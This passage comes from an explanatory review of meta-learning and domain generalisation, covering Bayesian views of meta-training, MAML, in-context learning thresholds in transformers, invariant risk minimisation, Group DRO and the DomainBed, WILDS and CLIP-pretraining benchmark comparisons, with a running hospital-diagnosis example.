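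Other losses lead to other Bayesian answers. A network that minimises squared error learns the average of a quantity given the data. For a hospital with an observed mean stay of 15 days, it would learn to answer 14 if hospitals' true means follow a normal distribution, and 12 if every true mean is either 8 or 12.

Bayesian predictions also come with a guarantee for individual environments. Because P(τ) is at least P(θ) · P(τ | θ), their total log loss exceeds that of a predictor that knows the environment by at most log(1/P(θ)). For a kind of hospital that makes up one in a thousand, the excess is at most 6.9 nats, however many patients the tool sees there. The bound is infinite if the prior gives that kind of hospital zero probability.

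This describes the best possible network. A trained network comes close only if its architecture can represent the Bayesian predictions, its training reaches the minimum, and the sample of environments is large. Ortega and colleagues note that even then, its accuracy in situations that never occurred in training, such as longer sequences, depends on how well it generalises.

### Comparing trained networks with exact answers

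*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested the theory on 14 distributions over environments, all simple enough to calculate the Bayesian answer. In ten cases, the network predicted the next observation from a random source, such as a die with unknown biases. In the other four, it repeatedly chose between two slot machines with unknown payouts, which also requires some exploration. The networks were LSTMs, a standard design with memory, and each episode lasted 20 steps. For every distribution, ten separately trained networks behaved almost exactly like the Bayesian agent. In the examples the paper plots, they continued to do so for 30 steps.

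Mikulik and colleagues also examined whether the networks and the Bayesian agents perform similar computations. They trained another network to translate the memory states of one into those of the other, and checked whether the translated states still led to the right outputs. Translating from the trained network to the Bayesian agent worked well, but the reverse was less accurate, probably because the trained network stores more than it needs. The sequences heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads have the same counts, and so lead to the same state in the Bayesian agent, but the network may store them as two different states. The counts alone don't determine which of the two a translation should produce.

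The match between states is weaker evidence than the match in behaviour, because even untrained networks often had states that were easy to translate. This is probably because a large random network gives every history its own memory state. The test conditions were also favourable, since a simulator supplied a new environment for every episode. Mikulik and colleagues acknowledge that in more complex problems the network may be unable to represent the Bayesian solution, or training may not reach it.

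### Learning a starting point

MAML, which Chelsea Finn, Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine published in 2017, learns less of the adaptation process. Its designers fix the update rule, which is ordinary gradient descent, and the algorithm learns only the parameters φ from which gradient descent starts. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Set φ to random values.
2. Draw a batch of training environments and split the data from each into a support set and a query set.
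3. In each environment i, make a temporary copy of the model and adapt it with a gradient step on the support set: φᵢ = φ − α∇Lᵢ(φ), where Lᵢ is the loss on the support set and α is the step size. (Some versions take several steps.)
4. Calculate each adapted copy's loss on the query set from the same environment.
5. Change φ in the direction that most reduces the sum of these query losses. This requires working out how a change in φ would alter the result of step 3.
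6. Discard the copies and return to step 2.

Pooled training would instead choose parameters that work well *before* adaptation, which may be a poor place to start from.

In the length-of-stay example, the model can be a single number, its estimate of a hospital's mean stay. If the loss is half the squared error, one gradient step of size α from the starting point φ gives φ + α × (observed mean − φ). MAML learns φ = 10. If α is 0.8, the estimate for the new hospital is 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 14, the same as with empirical Bayes. The starting point therefore acts as the prior's mean, and the step size reflects the prior's variance. In the basic algorithm, the designer chooses the step size.

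The example also shows why MAML needs separate query data. If it scored each adapted copy on the support set, a step size of 1 would look best because the copy would match the observed mean exactly, but a step size of 0.8 does better on new patients from the same hospital.

Fixing the update rule limits what the model can learn. If every hospital's true mean is either 8 or 12, no choice of φ and α in this one-number model can bring the expected squared error below 0.8. The Bayesian prediction has an expected squared error of about 0.27, because it is usually close to 8 or 12. A network with memory could learn to approximate the Bayesian prediction. But gradient descent usually keeps improving the fit as more data arrive, even in an unfamiliar environment, where a learned update rule may not work at all.

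The contrast is less sharp with deep networks, because their starting parameters also affect how they respond to a gradient step. Mikulik and colleagues cite work that interprets MAML as a hierarchical Bayesian model, and other work suggesting that MAML's solutions may be more like those of networks with memory than researchers had thought.

### A prior over only the training environments

By the log-loss derivation, training on a finite sample of environments produces a prior that covers only those environments. Suppose the company trains on ten hospitals and has practically unlimited patients from each. In the training data, θ takes only ten values, each with probability 1/10. The network that minimises the training loss is then the Bayesian predictor whose prior gives 10% to each of those hospitals and zero to every other hospital. If the longest true mean stay among the ten is 13 days,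 this predictor will never give an estimate above 13. At a hospital with a true mean of 15, data from more local patients would only shift more of its posterior probability to 13.

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) investigates whether real networks behave like this, using transformers, the type of network behind language models. A transformer can use a series of examples in its input to solve a new problem without changing its weights, which researchers call *in-context learning*. These examples are therefore its adaptation data.

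Raventós and colleagues trained a transformer on environments that were each a list w of eight numbers. An example consisted of eight random inputs x and an output y = w·x + noise, and the transformer had to predict each output from the previous examples (at most 15). The researchers drew M environments from a normal distribution and trained only on those, with new inputs and noise every time. They varied M from a handful to about a million, but kept the total at 128 million series of examples. Then they tested the transformer on new environments from the same distribution.

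They compared its predictions with two Bayesian benchmarks. The *memorising predictor*, which the paper calls dMMSE, uses a prior over only the M training environments, and no other predictor has a lower expected training loss. *Ridge regression* uses the full normal distribution as its prior, which makes it the best predictor for new environments. It does the calculation that turned 15 into 14, but in eight dimensions.

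With up to about 64 training environments, the transformer performed like the memorising predictor and did badly on new environments. With more, it moved towards ridge regression and did much better on new environments than the memorising predictor. Its training loss was then higher than the memorising predictor's would have been, so its success depended on not fully minimising the loss.

To locate the change more precisely, Raventós and colleagues increased the number of series from each environment while keeping M fixed. The extra data moved the transformer towards the memorising predictor when M was below a threshold between 2¹⁴ (16,384) and 2¹⁵ (32,768). Above the threshold, it moved the transformer closer to ridge regression, even though no new environments were added. The threshold was the same whether the extra data came from larger batches or more training steps.

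This is a lot of environments for a problem with eight unknown numbers. Sixty-four training environments contain 512 random numbers, which is enough information for a statistician who assumes a normal distribution with mean zero to estimate its variance to within about 6%. The statistician could then use ridge regression almost perfectly. The transformer needed so many environments because it didn't start with that assumption.

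Still, the threshold grew slowly with the number of unknowns in the problem (its dimension). It was about 2¹⁴, 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶ for dimensions 8, 16 and 32, so it roughly doubled each time the dimension did. But the number of environments that the memorising predictor would need to cover the possibilities grows exponentially with dimension. With 2²⁰ training environments, the transformer stayed close to ridge regression at all three dimensions, while the memorising predictor moved further from ridge regression as the dimension rose.

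### What sets the threshold

A natural explanation is that a network can't store thousands of environments, and several of Raventós and colleagues' results support it. A smaller transformer had a lower threshold, between 2¹¹ and 2¹² environments, and making it deeper or wider raised the threshold. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold but also made predictions worse.

Limited storage does more than blur the network's memory. Raventós and colleagues built a version of the memorising predictor that replaces each training environment with a cloud of similar ones, and chose the cloud size that gave the best results on new environments. The transformer still outperformed it.

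Training time also matters. Below the threshold, the small transformer's predictions first moved towards ridge regression and later away from it, as memorisation took over. The turning point came later with more environments, roughly in proportion to the square root of M. Above the threshold, the researchers saw no such turn, even when they trained the network four times as long, but they caution that one might have come with more training.

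Later work examines this competition between memorising and generalising more closely. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) describes Nguyen and Reddy's theory of how a network can generalise for a while and then stop. It also cites an analysis of a simplified transformer in which the switch between solutions is a second-order phase transition, meaning that behaviour changes continuously but its rate of change jumps at the threshold.

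*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) suggests that a transformer can memorise some of its training environments without memorising them all. The environments in the paper's experiments are random processes called chains, and the researchers measured memorisation separately for each one. With more than about 256 training chains, the transformer memorised only some of them. Extending a straight line well beyond the measurements suggests that it would memorise none above roughly 5,000. The researchers also made an estimate from how long memorisation takes, which seems to grow without limit near a critical number of chains, and the result was consistent with the first. They have not yet confirmed that this critical number exists.

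There is probably no universal threshold. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) studies problems where the output depends on one weighted sum of the inputs. It kept the total at 1.2 million series of examples and raised the number of training environments from 24 to 192, so the number of series per environment fell from 50,000 to 6,250. The performance gap between training and new environments narrowed for both learners it compared. The *kernel learner*, which uses fixed features, improved on new environments but got worse on the training ones. The *feature learner*, which also learns its features, mainly improved on new environments. The drop in performance on familiar environments that Raventós and colleagues observed may therefore depend on the type of learner.

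These results, like the theory, suggest that it's better to spread a fixed number of patient records over more hospitals, at least when every hospital still supplies plenty of patients. A company that can't get more hospitals may do better to stop training before memorisation sets in. The exact thresholds won't carry over from regression problems to hospitals. Raventós and colleagues raise a similar difficulty about language models, since it isn't clear how to divide a large collection of text into tasks and count them.

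### More environments or more training

In most experiments, training on more environments also means training for longer, so it is hard to tell which one helps. *Learning to Infer* separates the two effects for a network that estimates the parameters of a statistical model. Each environment is a simulated dataset with known parameters. The network takes the whole dataset as input and outputs an estimate. Training minimises the squared error, so the ideal estimate is the posterior mean of the parameters given the dataset.

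The prior can help a lot when each dataset is small. In one test, the network estimated the five coefficients of a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, from 250 observations. The simulator drew each coefficient uniformly between −2 and 2. The usual estimate, called the *maximum-likelihood estimate*, is the set of coefficients that makes the observed data most probable. It uses no information from other datasets.

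| Method | What it learns from other datasets | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | nothing | 0.284 |
| Ridge, tuned within each dataset | nothing | 0.260 |
| Ridge, tuned on 5,000 other datasets | one number, the strength of the penalty | 0.211 |
| Network | the whole estimation rule | 0.192 |

Ridge here means maximum likelihood with a penalty that pulls the coefficients towards zero. Tuning that penalty on other datasets is a simple form of empirical Bayes, and it achieved almost 80% of the network's improvement over maximum likelihood. In linear regression with 500 observations, the network did slightly worse than maximum likelihood (0.070 versus 0.068). When each dataset contains enough information, the prior adds little, and the network's approximation errors outweigh the benefit.

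The experiment on the number of environments used logistic regression with 8,000 observations per dataset. With so much data, the maximum-likelihood estimate is close to ideal, so the researchers measured how far the network's estimates were from it. Their metric, for which lower is better, was the mean squared distance divided by the mean squared error of the maximum-likelihood estimate.

| Training datasets | Passes through the data | Training steps | Relative distance |
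|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 200 | about 39,000 | 0.36 |
| 200,000 | 50 | about 39,000 | 0.34 |
| 200,000 | 200 | about 156,000 | 0.14 |

The middle row shows that four times as many datasets made almost no difference without extra training steps. The distance fell by more than half only in the bottom row, where the network had both more datasets and more steps. The researchers conclude that both matter. However, none of the three runs used 156,000 steps on the original 50,000 datasets, so the extra steps may account for nearly all of the improvement, or they may have helped only because there were new datasets to learn from.

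Overfitting to the training datasets doesn't seem to have been the main problem. The difference between training and test error was small throughout, falling from 0.0012 with 12,500 datasets to 0.00008 with 200,000. This is very different from training on ten hospitals, or even on the 1,000 regression problems with which Raventós and colleagues' transformer moved towards memorisation as it trained.

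The network also had an advantage because its designers specified the distribution of coefficients and drew the test datasets from it. In a check on real data, they used records of possible pulsars, stars that emit regular radio pulses. They trained the network on simulated datasets, calibrated it on one part of the records, and tested it on samples of 500 and 1,000 from the rest. The true coefficients are unknown, so they used the maximum-likelihood estimate from all the remaining records as a reference. On average, the network's estimates were closer to this reference than maximum-likelihood or ridge estimates from the same small samples. This result is encouraging, but the calibration data and test samples all came from a single collection of records.

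## Domain generalisation methods and how they compare with pooled training

A company that ships one fixed rule can't update a prior at the eleventh hospital, so it can only make better use of data from the hospitals it has already seen. Pooled training ignores which record came from which hospital. Since about 2011, researchers have proposed dozens of methods that use this information to find rules that keep working in new environments. They have tested these methods mostly on image classification, where pooled training has been hard to outperform.

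### The coloured digits

In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) constructed a problem on which pooled training fails badly. They started with MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and labelled the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as 1. Then they reversed a random quarter of the labels, so a classifier that recognises every digit would still get only 75% of the labels right. They coloured each image red or green according to its label, but swapped the colour in 20% of images in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test environment.

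| Rule | First training environment | Second training environment | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go by colour | 80% right | 90% right | 10% right |
| Go by digit | 75% right | 75% right | 75% right |

Pooled training favours colour because colour predicts the correct label for 85% of the training images. The pooled network was 87.4% accurate in the training environments but 17.1% accurate in the test environment, far worse than guessing. A network trained on greyscale versions of the same images was 73.0% accurate in the test environment.

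Colour's accuracy differs between the two training environments, while the digit's accuracy is the same in both. A learner that keeps the environments separate can use this difference as a sign that colour is unreliable. Only some of the methods below do so.

### Describing the environment to the predictor

*Marginal transfer*, which Blanchard and colleagues first proposed in 2011, gives the predictor both a patient's record and a summary of all the unlabelled records from the same hospital. The simplest summary would be the average of each blood marker, but the actual method uses kernels, which can capture the shape of the whole distribution. The learner then does ordinary pooled training on these longer inputs. It needs the environment labels only to group the records for each summary.

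Suppose one hospital's machine adds 4 to every reading of a marker. A predictor that uses only individual readings can't correct for this. The hospital's average reading is also 4 higher, though, so a predictor that uses the average as well can learn to raise its cut-off. This relaxes the rule that domain generalisation gets no adaptation data. The new hospital has to supply a batch of records, without diagnoses, before the predictor can diagnose anyone, but the predictor's parameters stay fixed. Raising the cut-off would be a mistake if the average were high for another reason, such as a larger share of sick patients.

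In the coloured-digits problem, unlabelled test images would reveal the reversal. Red goes with high digits and green with low ones in 65% of images in the first training environment, 70% in the second and only 30% in the test environment. But the predictor has to learn how to use this percentage from just the two training values, which give it little basis for predicting at 30%.

### Making environments look alike

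*Feature matching* uses a network that turns each input into a list of features, and penalises differences between the environments' feature distributions. In an early version from 2013, Muandet and colleagues used kernels to find a transformation that brings the distributions together while keeping what the inputs reveal about the labels. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe later versions, including CORAL, which matches the means and covariances of the features. Another, DANN, trains a second network to predict which environment an input came from, and trains the first network to produce features that make that prediction difficult.

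Albuquerque, Monteiro and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Distribution Matching*, offer a theoretical reason to match features. They prove that a rule's error in a new environment is at most the sum of four terms:

- the rule's average error in the training environments, weighted to resemble the new one as closely as possible
- the largest difference between any two training environments
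- the difference between the new environment and the closest mixture of training environments
- the disagreement between the new environment and that mixture about the correct labels.

An example of a mixture is a hospital where 30% of patients resemble those of hospital A and 70% those of hospital B. Feature matching reduces the second term. The last two terms depend on the new environment, so the learner can't measure them in training, and they can grow as the second term shrinks. Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, tested an older theory of this kind on networks from pooled training and found that it doesn't tightly explain how well those networks generalise.

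Matching feature distributions can also remove information needed for prediction. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease at one hospital and 40% at another. If the features have the same distribution at both hospitals, any rule based on them flags the same share of patients, q, at each. Its error rate is at least |q − 0.1| at the first hospital and |q − 0.4| at the second, so the two error rates add up to at least 0.3. The rule's average error rate across the two hospitals is therefore at least 15%, even if a perfect test for the disease exists.

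A variant called C-DANN avoids this by matching features separately for each label, so sick patients at one hospital should have similar features to sick patients at the other. It would also help with the coloured digits, because 80% of images with label 1 are red in one training environment and 90% in the other. Matching overall distributions does little to discourage the use of colour, since about half of all images are red in both environments. Arjovsky and colleagues agree that matching by label could in principle solve their problem, but add that it would fail if the mix of digits also changed between environments. A similar change could occur between hospitals if sick patients at one arrived at a later stage of the disease.

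### Looking for a classifier that is best everywhere

*Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) looks for features for which one classifier is the best choice in every training environment. Let Φ be the function that turns an input into features, let w be a classifier that turns features into a prediction, and let Rₑ be the loss in environment e. IRM chooses Φ and w to

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ), provided that w minimises Rₑ(w′∘Φ) among all classifiers w′ in every training environment e.

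A classifier that uses only colour should give a red image an 80% chance of having label 1 in the first environment and 90% in the second. No single classifier of this kind is best in both, so the condition excludes colour. A classifier that uses only the digit should give a high digit a 75% chance of having label 1 in both environments, so the condition holds.

Arjovsky and colleagues connect invariant risk minimisation (IRM) to causation. The way an outcome depends on its causes often stays the same when circumstances change, but its relationship to its effects may not. For example, a doctor's order for a scan may predict a disease well, but how often doctors order scans depends on local habits. IRM would reject the scan order as a predictor if its relationship to the disease differed between the training hospitals, without anyone having to draw a causal diagram.

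The condition makes the problem hard to solve, because checking it requires finding the best classifier in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use a simpler version, IRMv1, in which Φ itself outputs the prediction as a score:

minimise Σₑ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rₑ(w·Φ) at w = 1)²].

Here w is a number that multiplies every score. If the scores are right for an environment, making them all slightly larger or smaller doesn't reduce the loss, so the slope is zero. Suppose the scores are log-odds and the network uses only colour. Pooled training gives red images a score of 1.73, which corresponds to a probability of 85%. The ideal score is 1.39 in the first environment and 2.20 in the second, so neither slope is zero and both add to the penalty. A network that uses only the digit can avoid the penalty, because the ideal score is 1.10 in both environments. The designer chooses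 λ, the weight on the penalty, and IRMv1 with λ = 0 is pooled training.

On the coloured digits, IRM reached 70.8% in the training environments and 66.9% in the test environment, close to the greyscale network's 73.0%. It did less well in some later versions. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) also reports a version in which colour was the reliable feature and the digit the unreliable one, and the failures of IRMv1 were clearer there. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) describes a version in which each label had two colours, in a ratio of 60 to 40 in one training environment and 40 to 60 in the other. IRM did no better than pooled training there, or in another arrangement with four environments, although a greyscale network worked perfectly. The theory predicts this if the two labels shared no colours, because colour would then identify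 the label in every training environment and nothing in the data would mark it as unreliable.

### Guarding against the worst environments

*Group robust optimisation* (Group DRO) is a practical form of min-max training, which minimises the error in the worst training environment. During training, it gives more weight to environments where the current error is high.

Group DRO wouldn't have helped with the coloured digits. In the worse training environment, going by colour gives an error of 20% and going by digit gives 25%, so colour has the lower worst-case error. Arjovsky and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild conditions, a solution to the robust problem is also a point where the slope of some weighted average of the training errors is zero. If colour is the better predictor under every weighting of the training environments, Group DRO will also favour colour.

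*Quantile risk minimisation* is Eastwood and colleagues' search for the lowest error level that holds in a share α of environments. With only a few training environments, the learner has to estimate how errors vary across all environments by fitting a smooth curve to the errors it has observed, which lets it consider errors higher than any of them. In the coloured-digits problem, the errors from going by colour are 20% and 10%. A normal distribution fitted to these two values has a mean of 15% and a standard deviation of about 7%, so the error level that holds in 95% of environments is about 27%. Going by digit has an error of 25% in both environments, so the method prefers it at α = 0.95. At α = 0.9, the method would prefer colour, because its error level falls to 24%.

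This example also shows that the estimate is fragile, since it rests on two observations and an assumed distribution shape. It puts the test environment, where colour has an error of 90%, more than ten standard deviations from the mean. The learner picks the right rule because it counts variation against a rule, but it greatly underestimates the danger of relying on colour.

### How many environments invariance needs

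Two training environments were enough to show that colour was unreliable, but a learner may need many more when several features are unreliable. Suppose two measurements, A and B, depend on local practice. At the first hospital, sick patients average 3 on A and 1 on B, while healthy patients average −3 and −1. At the second hospital, sick patients average 1 on A and 3 on B, while healthy patients average −1 and −3. Individual patients vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 1.

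Although neither A nor B is stable across the two hospitals, their sum averages 4 for sick patients and −4 for healthy ones at both, so IRM's criterion does not rule it out. The sum misdiagnoses only 0.2% of patients at these hospitals. A genuine sign of the disease that averages 1 in sick patients and −1 in healthy ones, and varies as much as A or B alone, misdiagnoses 16%. At a new hospital where local practice is reversed, so that sick patients average −2 on both A and B, the sum misdiagnoses 99.8% of patients.

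A third training hospital would probably have exposed the problem. If sick patients there averaged 1 on both measurements, no weighted sum of A and B would have the same averages at all three hospitals. Elan Rosenfeld, Pradeep Ravikumar and Andrej Risteski proved in 2021 that, in a linear model of this kind, IRM is sure to find the right rule only if there are more training environments than unreliable features. Otherwise, some rule that uses the unreliable features satisfies IRM's condition and has a lower training error than the right one. They also showed that, for nonlinear features, a rule can look almost perfectly invariant in training and still behave like a rule from pooled training in a sufficiently different environment.

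Arjovsky and colleagues' guarantee for linear features needs about d − r + d/r environments, where d is the number of inputs and r is the number of independent combinations of inputs that the features keep. With 100 blood markers and five combinations, that is about 115 hospitals, which also have to differ enough from each other.

They call this requirement pessimistic, because two environments were enough for the coloured digits. They suspect that in many problems only the genuine features can have the same relationship to the label in two different environments. In 2021, Kartik Ahuja and colleagues found that IRM and pooled training perform similarly when only the mix of inputs changes between environments. But when some inputs are consequences of the label, as colour is in the coloured digits, pooled training stays wrong however much data it has, while IRM can come close to the right rule.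 This is a good argument for using IRM in problems of the second kind. But it doesn't reduce the number of environments IRM needs, and the coloured digits are an easy case because colour is their only unreliable feature, while a hospital's records could contain hundreds.

Pooled training doesn't solve this problem either. *Rural Readiness* (Dwork et al., 2026) cites Rosenfeld's work as identifying settings where invariance methods can't fundamentally improve on pooled training. In the example with A and B, invariance methods and pooled training would both rely on the sum and fail at the new hospital.

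### DomainBed

Comparisons between published methods used to be unreliable, because researchers used different networks, datasets and tuning procedures. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a common testing program called DomainBed to fix this. The 2021 conference version of their paper compares fourteen algorithms on seven image datasets. Two are versions of MNIST, one with coloured digits and one with rotated digits. The others include PACS, which contains photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and Terra Incognita, which contains pictures from wildlife cameras at different sites.

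They held out each environment in turn and trained on the rest. For every algorithm and held-out environment, they tried 20 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the weight of the penalty, and repeated the whole study three times. This required training 58,000 models. Except on MNIST, each model started from ResNet-50, a network already trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images.

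Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three ways of choosing which of the 20 models to keep. The first picks the model with the highest accuracy on images set aside from the training environments. The second, *leave-one-environment-out validation*, trains repeatedly, leaving out a different training environment each time, and picks the settings that work best on the environments left out. The third picks the model that does best on images from the test environment itself. This would be cheating in a real application, but it shows what an algorithm could achieve with ideal settings. The table gives average accuracy over the seven datasets.

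| Method | Selection on seen environments | Selection on a left-out environment | Selection on the test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 66.6 | 63.2 | 68.7 |
| Marginal transfer | 66.2 | 63.5 | 68.5 |
| CORAL | 67.5 | 65.0 | 69.2 |
| DANN | 66.1 | 63.4 | 67.7 |
| IRM | 65.4 | 62.0 | 66.9 |
| Group DRO | 64.8 | 62.7 | 67.9 |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that no algorithm beat pooled training by more than one point, but in their own table CORAL was 1.8 points ahead under leave-one-environment-out validation. They do report that no improvement was statistically significant. CORAL's lead was also much smaller in the first version of the paper, which compared nine algorithms. There it scored 63.9 under the same selection method, against 63.8 for pooled training. Other results also changed between the versions. With selection on seen environments, MMD, another feature-matching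 method, fell from 66.8 to 63.3, mostly because its accuracy on one dataset dropped from 39.4% to 23.4%, with a standard error of 9.5 points. Differences of a point or two in such tables are therefore weak evidence of a real difference between methods.

Replacing ResNet-50 with the smaller ResNet-18 lowered pooled training's accuracy by 3.7 points on the five datasets of natural images and drawings, much more than any algorithm gained over pooled training. The strong baseline also explains much of pooled training's success against older published results. On PACS, though, the best published method still beat pooled training, 87.8% to 85.5%.

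A tie with pooled training is a weak result for the more complicated methods, since many of them become pooled training when their penalty is zero. A random search over the settings of any of those methods can therefore find something close to pooled training.

### Choosing settings without seeing the test environment

IRM's result on the coloured digits depended heavily on how the researchers chose the settings. DomainBed averages accuracy on this dataset over three runs, each with a different environment held out, so its figures are not comparable with Arjovsky and colleagues' 66.9%.

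| Selection method | Pooled training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Seen environments | 51.5 | 52.0 |
| A left-out environment | 36.7 | 40.3 |
| Test environment | 57.8 | 67.7 |

IRM has a clear advantage only when the researcher can use the test environment to choose a model. When the test environment has reversed colours, choosing a model by its accuracy on images from the training environments favours the one that relies most on colour, because colour predicts the label correctly 85% of the time in those environments. Leaving out a training environment for validation doesn't solve this, because each model then trains on just one environment, so IRM has nothing to compare, and colour still works well in the one left out.

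Leave-one-environment-out validation is the natural choice for a learner that assumes its environments are drawn from a common distribution, because it imitates the arrival of a new one. But it did worse than selection on seen environments, by 3.4 points for pooled training. Coloured digits account for 2.1 of those points, and Terra Incognita and PACS for some of the rest. With three training environments, each trial model learns from only two, and the researcher judges each combination of settings on three left-out environments. More environments would reduce both problems.

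Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend that anyone who proposes an algorithm also specify how to choose its settings. This seems right, since a company can't use the eleventh hospital's records to decide how strong IRM's penalty should be.

### When there is little for invariance to fix

In most of the DomainBed datasets, unlike the coloured digits, the environment changes which images occur but hardly changes what their labels should be. A picture of a dog has the same label whether it is a photo or a sketch. Arjovsky and colleagues expected pooled training to do well in such cases, where people assign labels by looking at the image. They saw more use for invariance when the label comes from elsewhere, for example when a network has to predict the result of a biopsy from an X-ray.

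DomainBed's average measures how well these methods work on familiar image benchmarks. It is much weaker evidence about hospital records, where the meaning of a ward code or a scan order can change from place to place. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz acknowledge that their negative result holds only for their setting, and suggest medical imaging in different hospitals as a more realistic test.

In 2021, Pang Wei Koh, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues published WILDS, a benchmark on which they compared pooled training with CORAL, IRM and Group DRO. One of its datasets contains tissue images from five hospitals, three of them used for training, and the task is to detect tumours. Another contains pictures from 323 wildlife cameras, 243 of them used for training. On most of the datasets, the three methods did no better than pooled training, and sometimes they did much worse. The camera dataset makes this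 result harder to dismiss than DomainBed's, because it has far more environments. But people labelled those pictures by eye, so an animal's appearance should correspond to the same label at every site.

### Pretraining as a confound

Researchers now often start from networks such as CLIP, which was trained on hundreds of millions of images with captions. CLIP turns images and text into lists of numbers and learns to give an image and its caption similar lists. It can therefore classify a picture without further training, by checking whether the picture's list is closer to the list for "a photo of a dog" or "a photo of a horse". Such pretraining makes results on benchmarks like PACS harder to interpret. If the training environments are photos, paintings and cartoons and the test environment is sketches, the test environment is not new to a network pretrained on millions of sketches from the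 web.

Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, tried to separate what the network learned in pretraining from what methods learn from the training environments. Before any training on the benchmark, they measured how close the pretrained network placed each test image to the text of its correct label, which they call *alignment*. Alignment predicted accuracy after training much better than the image's similarity to its closest match in the pretraining data did.

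They then divided five of DomainBed's datasets into well-aligned and poorly aligned images. They removed images with very low alignment, many of which had wrong labels, and those with very high alignment, which often contained the label as text. The table gives average accuracy for a version of CLIP and for models trained from it. The first column uses the original datasets.

| Method | All images | Well aligned | Poorly aligned |
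|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without further training | 71.5 | 79.0 | 48.1 |
| Pooled training | 65.5 | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| CORAL | 65.0 | 70.6 | 45.8 |
| MIRO with MPA | 77.7 | 84.1 | 57.2 |
| CLIPood | 78.1 | 84.7 | 57.1 |
| Training that includes the test environment | 86.8 | 91.0 | 75.8 |

On average, pooled training left the network 6 points worse than it started. CLIPood beat pooled training by 12.6 points, a far larger gap than any in DomainBed. It averages the trained network's weights with the original ones and uses what CLIP learned about the labels' text. Its advantage doesn't come from comparing environments. MIRO keeps the network's features close to the original ones, and MPA averages the weights over the course of training. CORAL, which does compare environments, did slightly worse than pooled training.

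The size of CLIPood's lead may also depend on tuning. Teterwak and colleagues used the settings that each method's designers recommended, whereas Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz searched for good settings for every method. Pooled training with a lower learning rate or fewer steps would also have stayed closer to the original network, and might have kept more of what that network had learned.

CLIPood's accuracy fell from 84.7% on well-aligned images to 57.1% on poorly aligned ones. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly exploit pretraining and learn few new features that generalise. The comparison supports this, but some of the drop occurs because poorly aligned images often show the object small or among other things, which makes them harder for any network. Even the model trained on the test environment lost 15 points on them, a little over half of CLIPood's 28-point loss.

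Terra Incognita is the most relevant of the five datasets because its environments are real places rather than picture styles. CLIPood reached 58.5% on it, compared with 92.4% for the model that had also trained on images from the test site. On PACS, the two were almost equal, at 96.8% and 97.2%. A company that judged CLIPood by PACS would think the problem of new environments was nearly solved, but the method might perform poorly at a new camera site.

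The dispute over pooled training is therefore partly about what the term covers. Nobody has shown convincingly on these benchmarks that environment labels help much, and in *Rural Readiness*, Dwork and colleagues still describe carefully tuned pooled baselines as highly competitive with specialised methods. But simple pooled training from a strong pretrained network can be a poor choice, and techniques that preserve the network's earlier knowledge clearly improve on it.

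### What three training environments can test

PACS has four environments, and Khoee and colleagues use it to illustrate training on three and testing on the fourth. VLCS and Office-Home, two other datasets in DomainBed, also have four. The theoretical guarantees are weak with so few environments. In Li, Gouk and Hospedales's bound for pooled training, the term for having few environments is of order 1/√n for n training environments, which is 0.58 when n is three. Garg and colleagues' method of discarding features that don't work everywhere would have a 73% chance of keeping a feature that fails in a tenth of environments, even with unlimited data from each of the three training environments.

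A worst-case method has a similar problem. For any fixed rule, if the three training environments and the new one are independent draws, the new one has a 1 in 4 chance of being the worst of the four. With 99 training environments, the chance would be 1 in 100. Marginal transfer also needs many environments, because it learns how the right prediction depends on the summary of an environment, and three environments provide only three summaries. Albuquerque and colleagues consider estimates of the average error over all environments uninformative with a practical number of training environments, and base their method on similarity to mixtures of the training environments instead.

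Researchers also did not sample the environments in these benchmarks at random. They chose photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches because they look different, and sketches are not the natural next draw from any distribution over kinds of pictures. If a method does well when sketches are the test environment, its assumptions suit the shift from the other three styles to sketches. That result is little evidence of how the method would perform with a hundred randomly sampled hospitals.

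The benchmarks are still useful for someone who really has only three or four environments, as many companies do. For them, the results suggest starting with a strong pretrained network and preserving what it knows, and treating gains from environment labels with suspicion. (Conclusions about the methods themselves also have to allow for the small number of test environments.)

A better test of learning from sampled environments would vary the number of training environments while keeping the total number of examples fixed. For example, researchers could draw 3, 10, 30 and 100 cameras at random from the 243 in WILDS and test every method on the same set of unseen cameras. If environment labels are valuable, methods that use them should outperform pooled training by a growing margin as the number of cameras increases. The test would also need a dataset where the meaning of some feature changes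 between sites, because adding cameras can't reveal a benefit from invariance if pooled training isn't relying on anything unstable.

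## Reinforcement learning on a limited set of environments

In *reinforcement learning*, the learner takes actions that affect what it sees, whereas a diagnostic rule has no influence on which patient arrives next. The learner, called an *agent*, might be a delivery robot in a hospital, a program that plays a video game, or a language model that uses software tools. At each step it receives an observation, chooses an action and gets a reward. The rule it uses to choose actions is its *policy*, a run from start to finish is an *episode*, and the total reward over an episode is the *return*.

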